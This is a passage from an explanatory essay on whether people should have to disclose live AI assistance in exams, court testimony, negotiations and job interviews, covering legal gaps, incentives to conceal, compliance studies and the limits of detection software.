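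In 2020 Australia made it a crime to provide university students with exam answers commercially, punishable by up to two years in prison, but left universities to deal with the students themselves. It is unclear whether a company "provides" an answer that its model writes on request. A company that advertises its software for exams would find this harder to deny than the maker of a general chatbot would.

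These laws prohibit the help itself rather than requiring disclosure, so a seller couldn't avoid liability by telling customers to disclose it. Many oral exams also fall outside these laws, because each law applies only to certain institutions or exams.

### Witnesses with hidden prompts

Witnesses are supposed to testify from their own memory, so secret prompting can ruin testimony even if every suggested answer is true. In *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, a 2026 dispute in the English High Court over who owned a property company, one of the claimants wore smart glasses while giving evidence. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) reports that the other side's barrister became suspicious of the claimant's long pauses before answering.

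When the claimant took the glasses off, a voice came from his phone, and he said he thought ChatGPT had caused it. Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that the judge found that this explanation lacked "any credibility" and that the glasses had been connected to a phone call while the claimant was giving evidence. The call log showed repeated calls to a contact named "abra kadabra," whom the claimant described as a taxi driver, according to the Law Gazette. The judge rejected all of his evidence (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

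The helper here was a person, but an AI suggesting answers would have caused the same problem. Telling the judge about the help at the start would have been more honest, but the judge would probably have stopped the prompts. The witness was also using an interpreter, which courts accept because an interpreter conveys the witness's answer rather than supplying it.

Lawyers who prompt witnesses risk professional discipline as well as harm to their case. In *The Florida Bar v. James* (2021), Florida's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for 91 days for texting advice to a witness who was being questioned by telephone.

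### Gaps between places and tools

The duties vary most in ordinary bargaining, where no examiner or judge prohibits help. The table applies the recording and data protection rules to someone negotiating by phone to buy a van, assuming everyone is in the same jurisdiction.

| How the buyer gets help | California | Virginia | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends the seller's voice to a company that can use it for training | Probably needs the seller's consent | The buyer's own consent is usually enough | A dealer must inform the seller; a private buyer usually needn't |
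| Software transcribes on the laptop and deletes everything | Unclear | The buyer's own consent is usually enough | Same as above |
| The buyer types the seller's offers into a chatbot | No consent needed | No consent needed | A dealer may have to inform the seller |
| A friend silently listens in | Needs the seller's consent | The buyer's own consent is usually enough | Doesn't apply |

A buyer in California could therefore avoid asking for consent by quickly typing to the chatbot instead of letting it listen, and might get exactly the same advice. In Virginia, the buyer doesn't even have to tell the seller that software is listening. Of the three laws, the GDPR entitles the seller to the most information when the buyer is a dealer, but usually to none when the buyer is a private individual.

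The law leaves a similar gap in job interviews. A candidate in Virginia who signs no statement, invents no experience and reads correct answers from an overlay to a Virginia employer probably breaks no recording law, and the employer would struggle to prove fraud. The same candidate could owe the interviewer $5,000 for using a note-taker in a California interview, even if it suggested no answers.

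## Whether people would obey a disclosure duty

People may break a duty to disclose live AI assistance simply because they benefit from hiding it. Disclosure can lose them trust and money, and they avoid both losses if nobody finds out about the help. A job candidate, for example, could just not mention it.

### When hiding the help pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule if they expect to do better by breaking it than by doing something else. If an offence brings income Y, and the offender faces a punishment worth f with probability p, the expected utility of the offence is

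pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is how much the person values each outcome.

For someone who cares only about average dollars, the choice between hiding AI and disclosing it is simpler. Let D be the disclosure penalty, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. A self-interested user hides the help when

p × L < D.

Suppose disclosing AI help would cost a job candidate $10,000, perhaps through a lower salary offer, and getting caught hiding it would cost $50,000. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20% (10,000 / 50,000). At a 5% chance, hiding it costs $2,500 on average, a quarter of the cost of disclosing.

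*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that the incentive to under-report AI use grows with the importance of the work. In the formula, though, a better job raises both what a candidate loses by disclosing (D) and what they lose if caught hiding it (L), and only the ratio matters. These losses can be close, which is a problem for employers, because their main punishment is to withhold the job, and a candidate who discloses may lose that anyway. If a candidate would lose $10,000 by disclosing and $12,000 by getting caught, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 83% to make disclosure the better choice.

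Candidates can also do without AI. If the help is worth only $8,000 to them and disclosing it would cost them $10,000, nobody will disclose it, and they will stop using it once the chance of getting caught exceeds 16%. A duty could therefore reduce covert use even if nobody disclosed anything. That would be good in an interview that tests unaided ability, but bad if deaf candidates gave up their captions. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a model of an online platform whose creators can avoid AI, hide it or disclose it. In the model, penalties high enough to end all concealment can also discourage valuable uses of AI.

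In the dollar version, doubling the loss deters as well as doubling the chance of getting caught, and it usually costs less because it requires no extra investigators. Becker concluded that if offenders were neutral about risk, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of a huge punishment. But he also noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more, which could fit his model if offenders like taking risks.

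Later research mostly favours certainty of punishment over severity as a deterrent. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certainty. Severity can even backfire. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) reports Michael Mueller-Smith's finding that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals. Hiring has no close equivalent of prison, but certainty probably matters there too, because a candidate who feels sure that nobody will notice the overlay has little reason to care about the punishment.

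### Why silence doesn't give users away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed an argument, known as unravelling, that people may disclose without any law. Suppose five candidates came up with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their own answers, and each could prove it for free. If all of them kept quiet, the interviewer would assume the average, 50%, for each, so the candidate at 100% would offer proof. The average of the other four is 37.5%, so the candidate at 75% would then gain by offering proof too. The same reasoning applies to the candidates at 50% and 25%, until only the one at 0% is silent and the interviewer can infer that candidate's figure.

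The argument requires candidates to be able to prove what they disclose, and a candidate on a video call can't prove that they used no AI. Sharing the screen doesn't help, because the answer window may not appear in the shared image, or the software may be on a phone. A candidate who took every answer from AI can claim to have used none as easily as an honest candidate can. AI users could prove their use by showing the window, but they gain nothing by doing so. An interviewer who treats silence as a bad sign will therefore suspect honest candidates as well.

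Unravelling also requires the listener to suspect that the other person might be using AI. A van seller who has never heard of live AI assistance won't conclude anything from the buyer's silence. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete even where proof is possible. Makers of healthier food tend to add nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often don't. Compulsory labels have changed what people buy, but nobody can check a finished conversation the way a laboratory can check a food label.

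### What people do under similar rules

No study has measured whether people obey a duty to disclose live AI assistance. The closest evidence comes from other disclosure rules that are hard to police.

At King's Business School in London, a coursework coversheet included a compulsory declaration of AI use. Micallef and Petrovska (2026), in *Structuring Transparency*, report Chahna Gonsalves's finding that 74% of students didn't complete it. Students said they feared academic consequences, found the guidelines unclear and the enforcement inconsistent, and were influenced by their peers. Kohli, in *Disclosure or Disarray?*, describes the 74% as a share of only the students who had used AI. If the figure covers all students, some of those who left the form blank may have had no AI use to declare. Neither account gives the number of students. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*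 (2026) reports a survey at a law faculty in which 71% of 94 respondents said they don't indicate when they have used AI.

Better evidence of false answers comes from a London School of Economics course that asked its students twice whether they had used AI. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025), in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, report that 182 of 219 students first said they had not. When asked again, 55 of them changed their answer, which raised declared use from 17% to 42%. So about 60% of the students who eventually declared AI use had first denied it. Some may have misunderstood the question, since Grammarly was one of the most popular tools and a student might not think of a grammar checker as AI.

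Complying with a disclosure rule is probably easier in coursework than in a live conversation. The course may permit AI, so students who declare it aren't necessarily admitting to misconduct, and the teacher can examine the text afterwards. Job candidates who read from a forbidden overlay have more to lose by admitting it, but they might find it harder to lie to an interviewer's face than to leave a box blank on a form.

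Researchers have also been slow to disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed in their methods or acknowledgments that AI had helped with the writing. For early 2025, the paper estimates that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The method can't distinguish light editing, which some journals exempt, from writing whole passages, and many papers that didn't disclose AI use may therefore have broken no rule. AI use grew just as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

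Disclosure was much more common at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosures in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to one conference and 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at the other, although neither strictly enforced its policy. One encouraged a separate section on AI use and the other had a checklist, so authors were unlikely to overlook the question. Computer scientists may also expect less disapproval. But most authors who disclosed AI use admitted only to harmless help, such as polishing the text, and 95 papers at the larger conference contained the same statement word for word. These rates show that people will often disclose when they have little to lose, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a candidate with scripted answers would do.

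Influencers paid to promote products have a stronger motive to hide the payment, because followers may trust an advertisement less than a friendly recommendation. In 2024, European authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The share of individual posts with a disclosure could be much higher, since an influencer who labelled nine out of ten wouldn't count as systematic. Lewis Silkin notes that 16% used inadequate wording such as "collaboration." Anyone can check a public post for a missing label, which isn't possible with a private call, so the low rate is more discouraging for a duty that covers conversations.

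Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain hiring software, publish the results and notify applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit or notice therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

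Fines under the law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software an employer uses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors called enforcement "ineffective." They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A duty on job candidates would have the same weakness, because an interviewer who can't see the overlay wouldn't know to complain. It would also share the law's problem of scope. If candidates had to disclose only software that supplies the substance of an answer, many would decide their keyword prompts didn't count.

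### The price of honesty

A weakly enforced duty leaves people who obey it worse off than people who don't. In the salary example, an honest user loses $10,000, while a dishonest user with a 5% chance of getting caught loses $2,500 on average. Times Higher Education likewise warns that students' AI declarations risk "punishing honesty, rewarding deception."

The people who disclose are also unlikely to be typical users. *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) warns of an "enforceability paradox", in which students who used AI lightly or with permission are the most likely to declare it and those who misused it are the least likely. In the paper's student survey, 46% supported compulsory declarations, 19% opposed them and 35% were neutral.

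In an interview, this could leave the employer worse informed than before. Take the earlier example of 100 applicants, 30 of them able, where 30% of each group use AI and 90% of users pass. If all the users conceal it, 46% of the passes come from able people. Suppose a duty leads the able users to disclose, because they expect to do well if the employer tests them again, while the less able users stay silent. The passes with no disclosed AI use then include 16.8 able people and 28.7 less able people, so only 37% are able. Everyone who passes and discloses AI use is able, but an employer who rejects anyone who admits using AI would lose those candidates.

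Real candidates wouldn't divide so neatly, but the example shows why an employer shouldn't assume that a candidate who discloses is worse than one who doesn't. Jeannie Marie Paterson, who directs an AI ethics centre at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that disclosure shouldn't be the only basis for penalizing students who break AI rules, because dishonest students would then have an advantage. An assisted answer doesn't prove ability either, but an employer could offer a candidate who discloses another interview instead of rejecting them. This would reduce the disclosure penalty most for candidates who can do the job.

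### What a rule could still change

Supporters of a duty can reply that the disclosure penalty in the formula would shrink if disclosure became normal, because disclosing would attract less suspicion. In the bargaining game with "AI" and "Human" labels, the "AI" label hurt players much less when everyone in the group had it. If the disclosure penalty in the salary example fell from $10,000 to $2,000, a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough to make hiding AI use worse, on average, than disclosing it.

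Many people also follow rules they could safely break. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to. The students were describing their own behavior, and many applicants to Henry Kirk's agency reportedly ignored a similar instruction, but a rule can be useful without persuading everyone.

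Rewards can also encourage disclosure. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a university course that gave extra credit for disclosing AI use. Teams reported using AI in 25 of 38 submissions for one assignment and 17 of 39 for the next. Nobody knows how many other teams used it without reporting it, so these figures aren't compliance rates, but they suggest that students will disclose AI use when disclosure benefits them.

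New norms may take years to develop, or fade quickly. He and Bu found that the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, a large relative increase but still a tiny share. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale studied cancer journals that in late 2023 banned reviewers from using AI. AI-generated text in reviews dropped for one quarter, then started rising again. This was a ban rather than a disclosure rule, but the brief drop suggests that announcing a rule isn't enough to keep people following it.

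A rule can also make people say whether they use AI, so that they can't hide it without lying. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) proposes that every author make a declaration, even if it says only that they used no tools. A missing declaration would then stand out, and journals could treat failure to disclose inappropriate use as misconduct. Similarly, a candidate who has to answer "Are you using AI?" can't later claim to have forgotten to mention it. Some people who would stay silent won't tell a direct lie, and those who do lie risk a heavier punishment. In the London course, at least 30% of the students who first answered "no" later changed their answer, which shows that a direct question doesn't always get the truth at first, but that asking again can help.

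Companies are easier to hold to a disclosure duty than individuals. They keep records, employ people who might report a violation and hold far more conversations. If each undisclosed use has a 0.1% chance of being discovered, a job candidate with one interview can ignore the risk, but a dealer with 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. Businesses seem to respond to such risks. Roy Lee said most of Cluely's business customers had switched off its invisibility feature because of legal worries.

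Companies can also enforce disclosure among their users. According to *How to Disclose?* (2026), the crowdfunding site Kickstarter requires creators to disclose AI use, may suspend projects that don't, and bars people who deliberately misrepresent their projects from submitting more. Projects that disclosed AI use did worse than similar projects that didn't, so creators have a reason to hide it, but those who want to use the site again risk being barred. An online marketplace could treat van dealers the same way, but it would have much less influence over a private buyer who needs one van and may never return.

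## Detecting undisclosed assistance

Whether people benefit from hiding AI help depends on the chance of getting caught, which in most conversations depends on whether the listener notices anything. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied a version of this problem by having people speak someone else's words.

### What people notice on their own

In the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, began sending people into conversations to repeat what a second person told them through a hidden earpiece. Practised speakers can do this with a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds. Milgram called the pair a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, the poet in a French play who gives an inarticulate nobleman the words to woo a woman. In one pilot study, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children without suspecting that Milgram was supplying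 the answers.

Milgram never formally published this work. Corti repeated two of the pilot studies in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015). People still failed to notice that the speaker was voicing someone else's words, even when an adult spoke for a child or a child spoke for an adult.

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. In their third study, 41 people thought they were having a ten-minute chat with another participant. For 21, the chatbot's replies appeared as text, and 14 of these said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a machine. The other 20 sat facing a woman who repeated the chatbot's words, and only 3 said the same. Her replies took about four to six seconds on average, partly because a researcher had to type each of the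 participant's remarks into the chatbot.

The people who met her noticed that something was wrong with the conversation and attributed it to her. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about shyness or disability.

Chatbots were crude in 2015, so the experiment can't show how well today's AI would avoid detection, but it does show that detection depends heavily on what people expect. In Corti and Gillespie's first study, the chatbot was equally crude, but participants knew that one of two speakers was voicing it, and 18 of 20 picked the right one.

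Looking for signs of undisclosed AI assistance helps less now than it used to. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people in Finland put written questions to a human and to ChatGPT 5.2, then say which was which. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. When participants judged by language, often by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, they were wrong more often than right. An interviewer has a harder task, because there is no second set of answers known to be human for comparison.

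Interviewers who have heard of these products may therefore suspect more candidates than the unsuspecting interviewers in the interviewing.io experiment did, but be no better at telling which ones are using AI.

Some assistants also leave the listener very little to notice. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes a prototype that occasionally whispers one to three words into the user's ear, leaving the user to compose every sentence.

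### Delay and gaze

Companies now sell software that looks for signs of AI help during a call. Most accuracy figures for interviews come from these companies' employees, while the independent tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover exams and written text.

*State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) describes one signal that the interview company Fabric looks for: a steady delay of three to five seconds before every answer. People normally answer easy questions faster than hard ones, but someone waiting for software may take equally long over both. A steady delay is a better signal than slowness alone, since many honest candidates are slow, but it can have other causes. A deaf candidate has to wait for captions on every question, someone working in a second language may pause to translate each one, and a poor connection delays every answer.

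Gaze is the other well-known signal. Vijayvergiya claims that people look up or to the side when thinking, but move their eyes from left to right and then snap back when reading. That may distinguish reading from thinking, but it can't show what the candidate is reading, which could be captions, the job advertisement or their own notes, which many interviewers allow. Vijayvergiya gives no figures for how well either signal works alone.

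A vendor quoted by SHRM Labs recommends combining signals, which can reduce errors, but only if the errors have different causes. Captions delay a candidate's answers and make their eyes move in a reading pattern. Software that counts these as independent evidence will overestimate the chance that the candidate is cheating.

### Speech and wording

Reading aloud sounds different from talking. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) explains that hesitations, repetitions and corrections are usually signs of spontaneous speech, because they come from the effort of working out what to say.

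*SEAM* (Kovalev and Manocha, 2026) describes a program that classifies eight-second stretches of English speech as scripted or spontaneous. It was right about 95% of the time on 720 clips from interviews. This isn't an independent test, because both researchers work at Symbal AI, which is developing the program for interviews, and the clips aren't public. But they did check for an important weakness, reliance on recording quality. When they removed the steps meant to prevent it in a smaller training run, accuracy on the interview clips fell from 85% to 69%. Accuracy improved on the recordings used to develop the program, so a vendor that tests only on its own familiar data could easily miss this problem.

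The 95% also measures how well the program predicts whether a listener would think an answer sounds scripted, which is different from knowing whether software wrote it. People listened to the clips and labelled them by how scripted they sounded, and the first two listeners agreed on 84% of them. Good candidates rehearse, and someone who has told the story of a failed product launch in six interviews will sound scripted by the seventh. A candidate who gets one keyword from an AI and builds a sentence around it may sound spontaneous.

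A program that recognizes reading well can still mistake many honest speakers for readers. *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio* (2024) cites an earlier classifier that was right about 93.7% of read segments but only 69.5% of spontaneous ones, so it would have labelled about three in ten spontaneous segments as reading. A likely reason, given in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026), is that spontaneous speech varies much more from person to person. Kovalev and Manocha's program also did worse in the five other languages they tried, and they intend it only to prompt a human review.

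Software can also analyse the words themselves. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) summarizes several tests of programs that detect AI-written text. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth graders. A 2026 comparison of four detectors found that false positives had become rare, but only 40 of its 160 documents were entirely human-written, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 5%. These tests used whole essays or papers. A spoken answer gives a detector far fewer words, and the speaker may have rephrased the AI's wording.

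### Activity on the device

Online exam software can record when someone copies a question or switches to another window. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) analysed such records for 52 programming students in Turkey who took an exam in a supervised computer laboratory. About 33% showed suspicious behaviour, which included selecting text, right-clicking and leaving the exam window, though some students simply select text as they read.

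*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) applied a different rule to the same exam. The new rule ignored text selection, counted copying instead, and labelled students "high-risk" if they did anything suspicious on at least five of the 25 questions. It labelled 44% of students high-risk, 11 percentage points more than the earlier rule. The increase came entirely from the change of rule, since both were applied to the same student behaviour.

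These records are still fairly strong evidence that something was wrong. Most of the flagged students behaved suspiciously on more than half of the questions, which stray clicks are unlikely to explain. Of the 23 high-risk students, 13 scored 80 or more, while none of the other 29 did. But the records can't show whether a student had opened a chatbot, a search engine or a page of notes, and nobody established who had cheated.

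Akçapınar also tried to predict which students would be labelled high-risk from their activity on the course website months before the exam. At the usual threshold, the model correctly flagged 14 of the 23 high-risk students and wrongly flagged 5 of the 29 others. At a lower threshold, it correctly flagged 21 but wrongly flagged 14. Akçapınar suggests using such predictions to offer students help and never to discipline them, which seems right, since the students hadn't yet sat the exam.

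Copying and pasting can have innocent causes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which studied AI use in online surveys, notes that honest people may copy text to look up an unfamiliar term. In a spoken interview, the candidate does not need to copy anything, so this evidence is mostly missing. Activity on one computer also cannot show what is happening on another device.

### Comparing two performances

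An organization can also compare people's unsupervised work with their supervised work. Topaz and Bahl examined a case at Brown University, where an economics professor gave a take-home midterm in spring 2026. The average score was 96, and about 40 of the 86 students got full marks. The professor then announced a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or missed the exam, and the other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, down from 95.7 on the midterm.

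A harder final could explain a lower average, but it would not easily explain why students who did well on the midterm were no more likely than others to do well on the final. The correlation between the two scores was 0.06, compared with about 0.6 in studies of supervised and unsupervised tests from before modern chatbots. Topaz and Bahl conclude that something had almost completely eliminated the relationship between the two scores. Widespread AI use would have that effect, but so would a final on substantially different material.

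The scores can't be used to tell which students used AI. An employer has the same problem if candidates do very well in remote interviews and badly in person. The pattern is a good reason to distrust the remote interviews, but any particular candidate may just have had a bad day.

### Why a flag rate is not a cheating rate

Fabric reported that 38.5% of candidates in its 19,368 interviews were "flagged for cheating behavior" by its software. Vijayvergiya's article treats all of them as cheaters when it says that roughly four in ten candidates cheat. But the software flagged anyone whose estimated probability of cheating was above 40%. If those probabilities are accurate, a candidate at 45% is more likely honest than not, yet Fabric counts that candidate as a cheater.

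Fabric says that it detects 85% of cheating but gives no false positive rate, which is the share of unassisted people whom the software wrongly flags. Without that number, nobody can work out how many candidates cheated. If b is the base rate, s the share of users whom the software flags and f the false positive rate, then

share flagged = s × b + f × (1 − b).

Assuming Fabric's 85% detection rate is correct, a flag rate of 38.5% means that about 42% of candidates were using AI if the software wrongly flags 5% of honest candidates, but only about 15% were if it wrongly flags 30%. If it wrongly flags 38.5% of honest candidates, the same flag rate could occur even if nobody used AI.

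Other findings in the article have the same problem. Among people who interviewed more than once, Fabric's software flagged 30% every time, and Vijayvergiya concludes that these people cheat as a deliberate strategy. But the software would also keep flagging an honest person who habitually looks aside while thinking. Vijayvergiya also takes it as proof that cheating works that 61% of flagged candidates scored high enough to pass. But the article advises interviewers to treat a perfect solution with no hesitation as suspicious. Software that follows this advice will flag some candidates because they are good, and good candidates pass more often.

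None of this shows that the true rate is low. Fabric may well have detected thousands of people using AI, but an employer can't tell from its figures how many.

### One thousand interviews

Even a detector with known, fairly low error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an employer uses software to check 1,000 interviews, and it catches 80% of candidates who use AI assistance and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't.

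If 200 of 1,000 candidates use AI, the software catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so 80% of its flags are correct. If only 20 use AI, it catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so only about 25% of its flags are correct.

| Candidates using AI | Users flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
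| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but when few candidates use AI, there are many more honest ones it can wrongly flag. An employer who rejected everyone flagged in the last row would turn away three honest candidates for every one who used AI.

The surveys of job seekers don't show which row is realistic, because they count anyone who has ever had live help. The share of candidates using AI in any one set of interviews could be much lower, though for remote programming jobs it could be higher. A lower false positive rate makes flags much more reliable. At a rate of 1%, about 62% of flags would be right even if only 2% of candidates used AI.

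A flag can still be useful when it is probably wrong. In the last row, a flagged candidate is about 12 times as likely to be using AI as a candidate picked at random. That justifies asking another question or holding a second interview, but not rejecting someone.

### Human reviewers

Vendors often respond to concerns about false positives by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested how well this safeguard works at their employer, Duolingo, which runs an online English test. One of Duolingo's programs analyses typing rhythm to detect test takers copying text from elsewhere. Duolingo estimates that the program wrongly flags about 1% of honest test takers, and human proctors then check the video.

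The researchers attached fake alerts to 170 test sessions that neither the program nor the proctors had found suspicious. The proctors, who didn't know the alerts were fake, rejected only 50% of them. Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second set of 170 sessions, they rejected 71% of the fake alerts. They also rejected more of the program's real alerts, 13% instead of 9%, and some of those rejected alerts were probably correct.

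If 10 in every 1,000 honest people trigger a false alert, then at these rates the reviewers would clear five of them under the old rules and seven under the new ones. Reviewers might clear fewer in practice, because the researchers attached their fake alerts to sessions that looked entirely normal. An honest person who actually triggers an alert has probably typed in an unusual way, and may look more suspicious on video too.

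Reviewers can also add their own bias. In the first experiment, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about American, Canadian and French test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second experiment, the rates were 87% and 71%, a gap that could be due to chance. Each group had fewer than 31 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the first gap is too large to dismiss. The fake alerts had nothing to do with nationality, so the difference must have come from the human review.

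Duolingo deserves credit for running and publishing an experiment that made its process look bad. Its proctors could replay a recording, whereas an interviewer who gets an alert during a call has to judge it while listening to the candidate.

### Detection and concealment

Detectors look for traces that current products leave. Once a detector becomes popular, the makers of those products have a reason to remove the traces, and detector makers then have to find new ones. Yangcheng Evening News found Chinese products already advertised as able to defeat particular monitoring methods, while employers were adding second cameras and software that reports unusual movements. Liu Ning, who heads a robotics institute at Jinan University in Guangzhou, expects this contest to last and compared it to the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

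The makers of assistance tools have an advantage, because they can buy a detector and keep changing their product until the detector misses it. Employers rarely learn about their mistakes, because a candidate who uses AI undetected looks like an honest one, and those wrongly rejected never get the chance to prove they were honest.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) proposes altering the images of questions in written assignments so that humans can still read them correctly but AI models tend to choose a particular wrong answer. A student who gives many of these wrong answers has probably copied them from an AI. The method is designed to catch at least 95% of students who copy throughout, and to wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 others. But these figures assume that the AI models stay the same, and companies replace them every few months. The method also needs a long series of questions that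 the examiner prepares in advance, so it would be hard to use in a conversation.

Detection is easier when the organization controls the device and the room. When job candidates interview on their own computers, they decide what to install, and the camera shows only part of the room, so the employer has to guess from eye movements and pauses. An employer that supplies the computer and has someone in the room can prevent most of the help directly and has much less to infer.

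Controlling only the room or only the computer may not be enough. The Turkish students took their exam in a supervised room, but some used their own computers, and at least a third of the class still behaved suspiciously. Supervising the room also does little to prevent the use of an earpiece unless somebody checks for one.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring may deter people even if it catches almost nobody. Futurism's *Placebo Effect* describes a test of Proctorio, a program that monitors online exams, in which researchers told six students to cheat. The software flagged none of them, and a human check caught one. With only six cheaters, the software could have missed them all by chance even if it normally caught a third. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* concludes that such software seems to work mainly because students know it is there, and predicts that the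 effect will fade as they learn to get around it.

*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* found that scores were lower under supervision in 9 of 14 recent studies. Either less cheating or more anxiety would explain this. In *Navigating the Transition to Remote Online Examinations in Undergraduate Medical Education*, 78% of about 400 medical students said the monitoring system increased their stress, while 69% thought it discouraged cheating. If anxious people do worse because a camera is recording them, monitoring makes the test less valid for them, even though it also protects validity by discouraging cheating.

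Disabled people often bear more of this burden. In *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American students who had formal exam accommodations. Many feared that the software would misread their movements, and trying not to look suspicious distracted them from the exam. According to earlier reports, monitoring systems have flagged students for fidgeting or for stimming, the repetitive movements that some autistic people use to calm themselves, and one student was thrown out of a test for using a zoom function. Sixteen interviews can't show how often such errors happen, but a false accusation is serious even if rare.

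*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites a study in which face-detection software flagged women with darker skin significantly more often than men or lighter-skinned women. A detector with an average false positive rate of 5% could therefore have a rate of 3% for most people and 15% for a minority.

Monitoring also intrudes on people's homes. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a program that kept running on students' computers after their exams had ended. *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* describes a case in which a judge held that a university had violated a student's rights by making him show his room on camera. Because the university was public, the ruling doesn't stop a private employer from asking for the same. The van seller who objects to software analysing their voice would have just as much reason to object to software that checks whether the buyer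 is using such software.

EU law almost entirely rules out using emotion recognition to detect undisclosed assistance. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) describes a system that uses facial expressions and head movements, including signs of "emotional leakage," to judge how honestly applicants present themselves. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools has applied since February 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices, the ban also covers recruitment, but eye tracking that only records where an examinee is looking does not count as emotion recognition. An employer in the EU may therefore be able to check whether a candidate seems to be reading, but not whether the candidate seems nervous. Nervousness would be poor evidence of assistance anyway, since most people are nervous in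 interviews.

### What a duty can do if detection stays weak

A disclosure duty can make detection fairer. If a candidate tells the human resources department beforehand that they use captions, the department can discount flags for the delays and eye movements that captions cause. Without a duty or an invitation to disclose, the candidate would have to explain the captions after being accused, when the explanation sounds like an excuse.

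A disclosure duty also makes a breach easier to prove when evidence turns up, as it did when a voice came from the High Court witness's phone. Without a duty, an employer may have to show that the software supplied a particular answer and that the candidate presented it as their own. If the duty is clear, the employer only has to show that the software was running and the candidate hadn't mentioned it.

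Even with a duty to disclose, people can't safely assume that someone who says nothing isn't using AI. If a fifth of 1,000 candidates use AI without disclosing it and the software catches 80% of them, 40 of the 800 candidates it clears are still using AI. That would reduce the share from 20% to 5%, but it depends on a detection rate that nobody has independently confirmed for interviews. In a private van sale there is usually no detection software and no second conversation, so a duty would depend almost entirely on the buyer's honesty.

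## Rules and formats that could replace or support disclosure

An organization that can't detect hidden AI help can still make it harder to use, or allow it openly so that nobody needs to hide it. Anyone can ask about it before a conversation starts, and governments could put duties on the companies that make the software. These options differ in who must act, and some achieve little unless someone can catch violators.

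### Back to the exam centre

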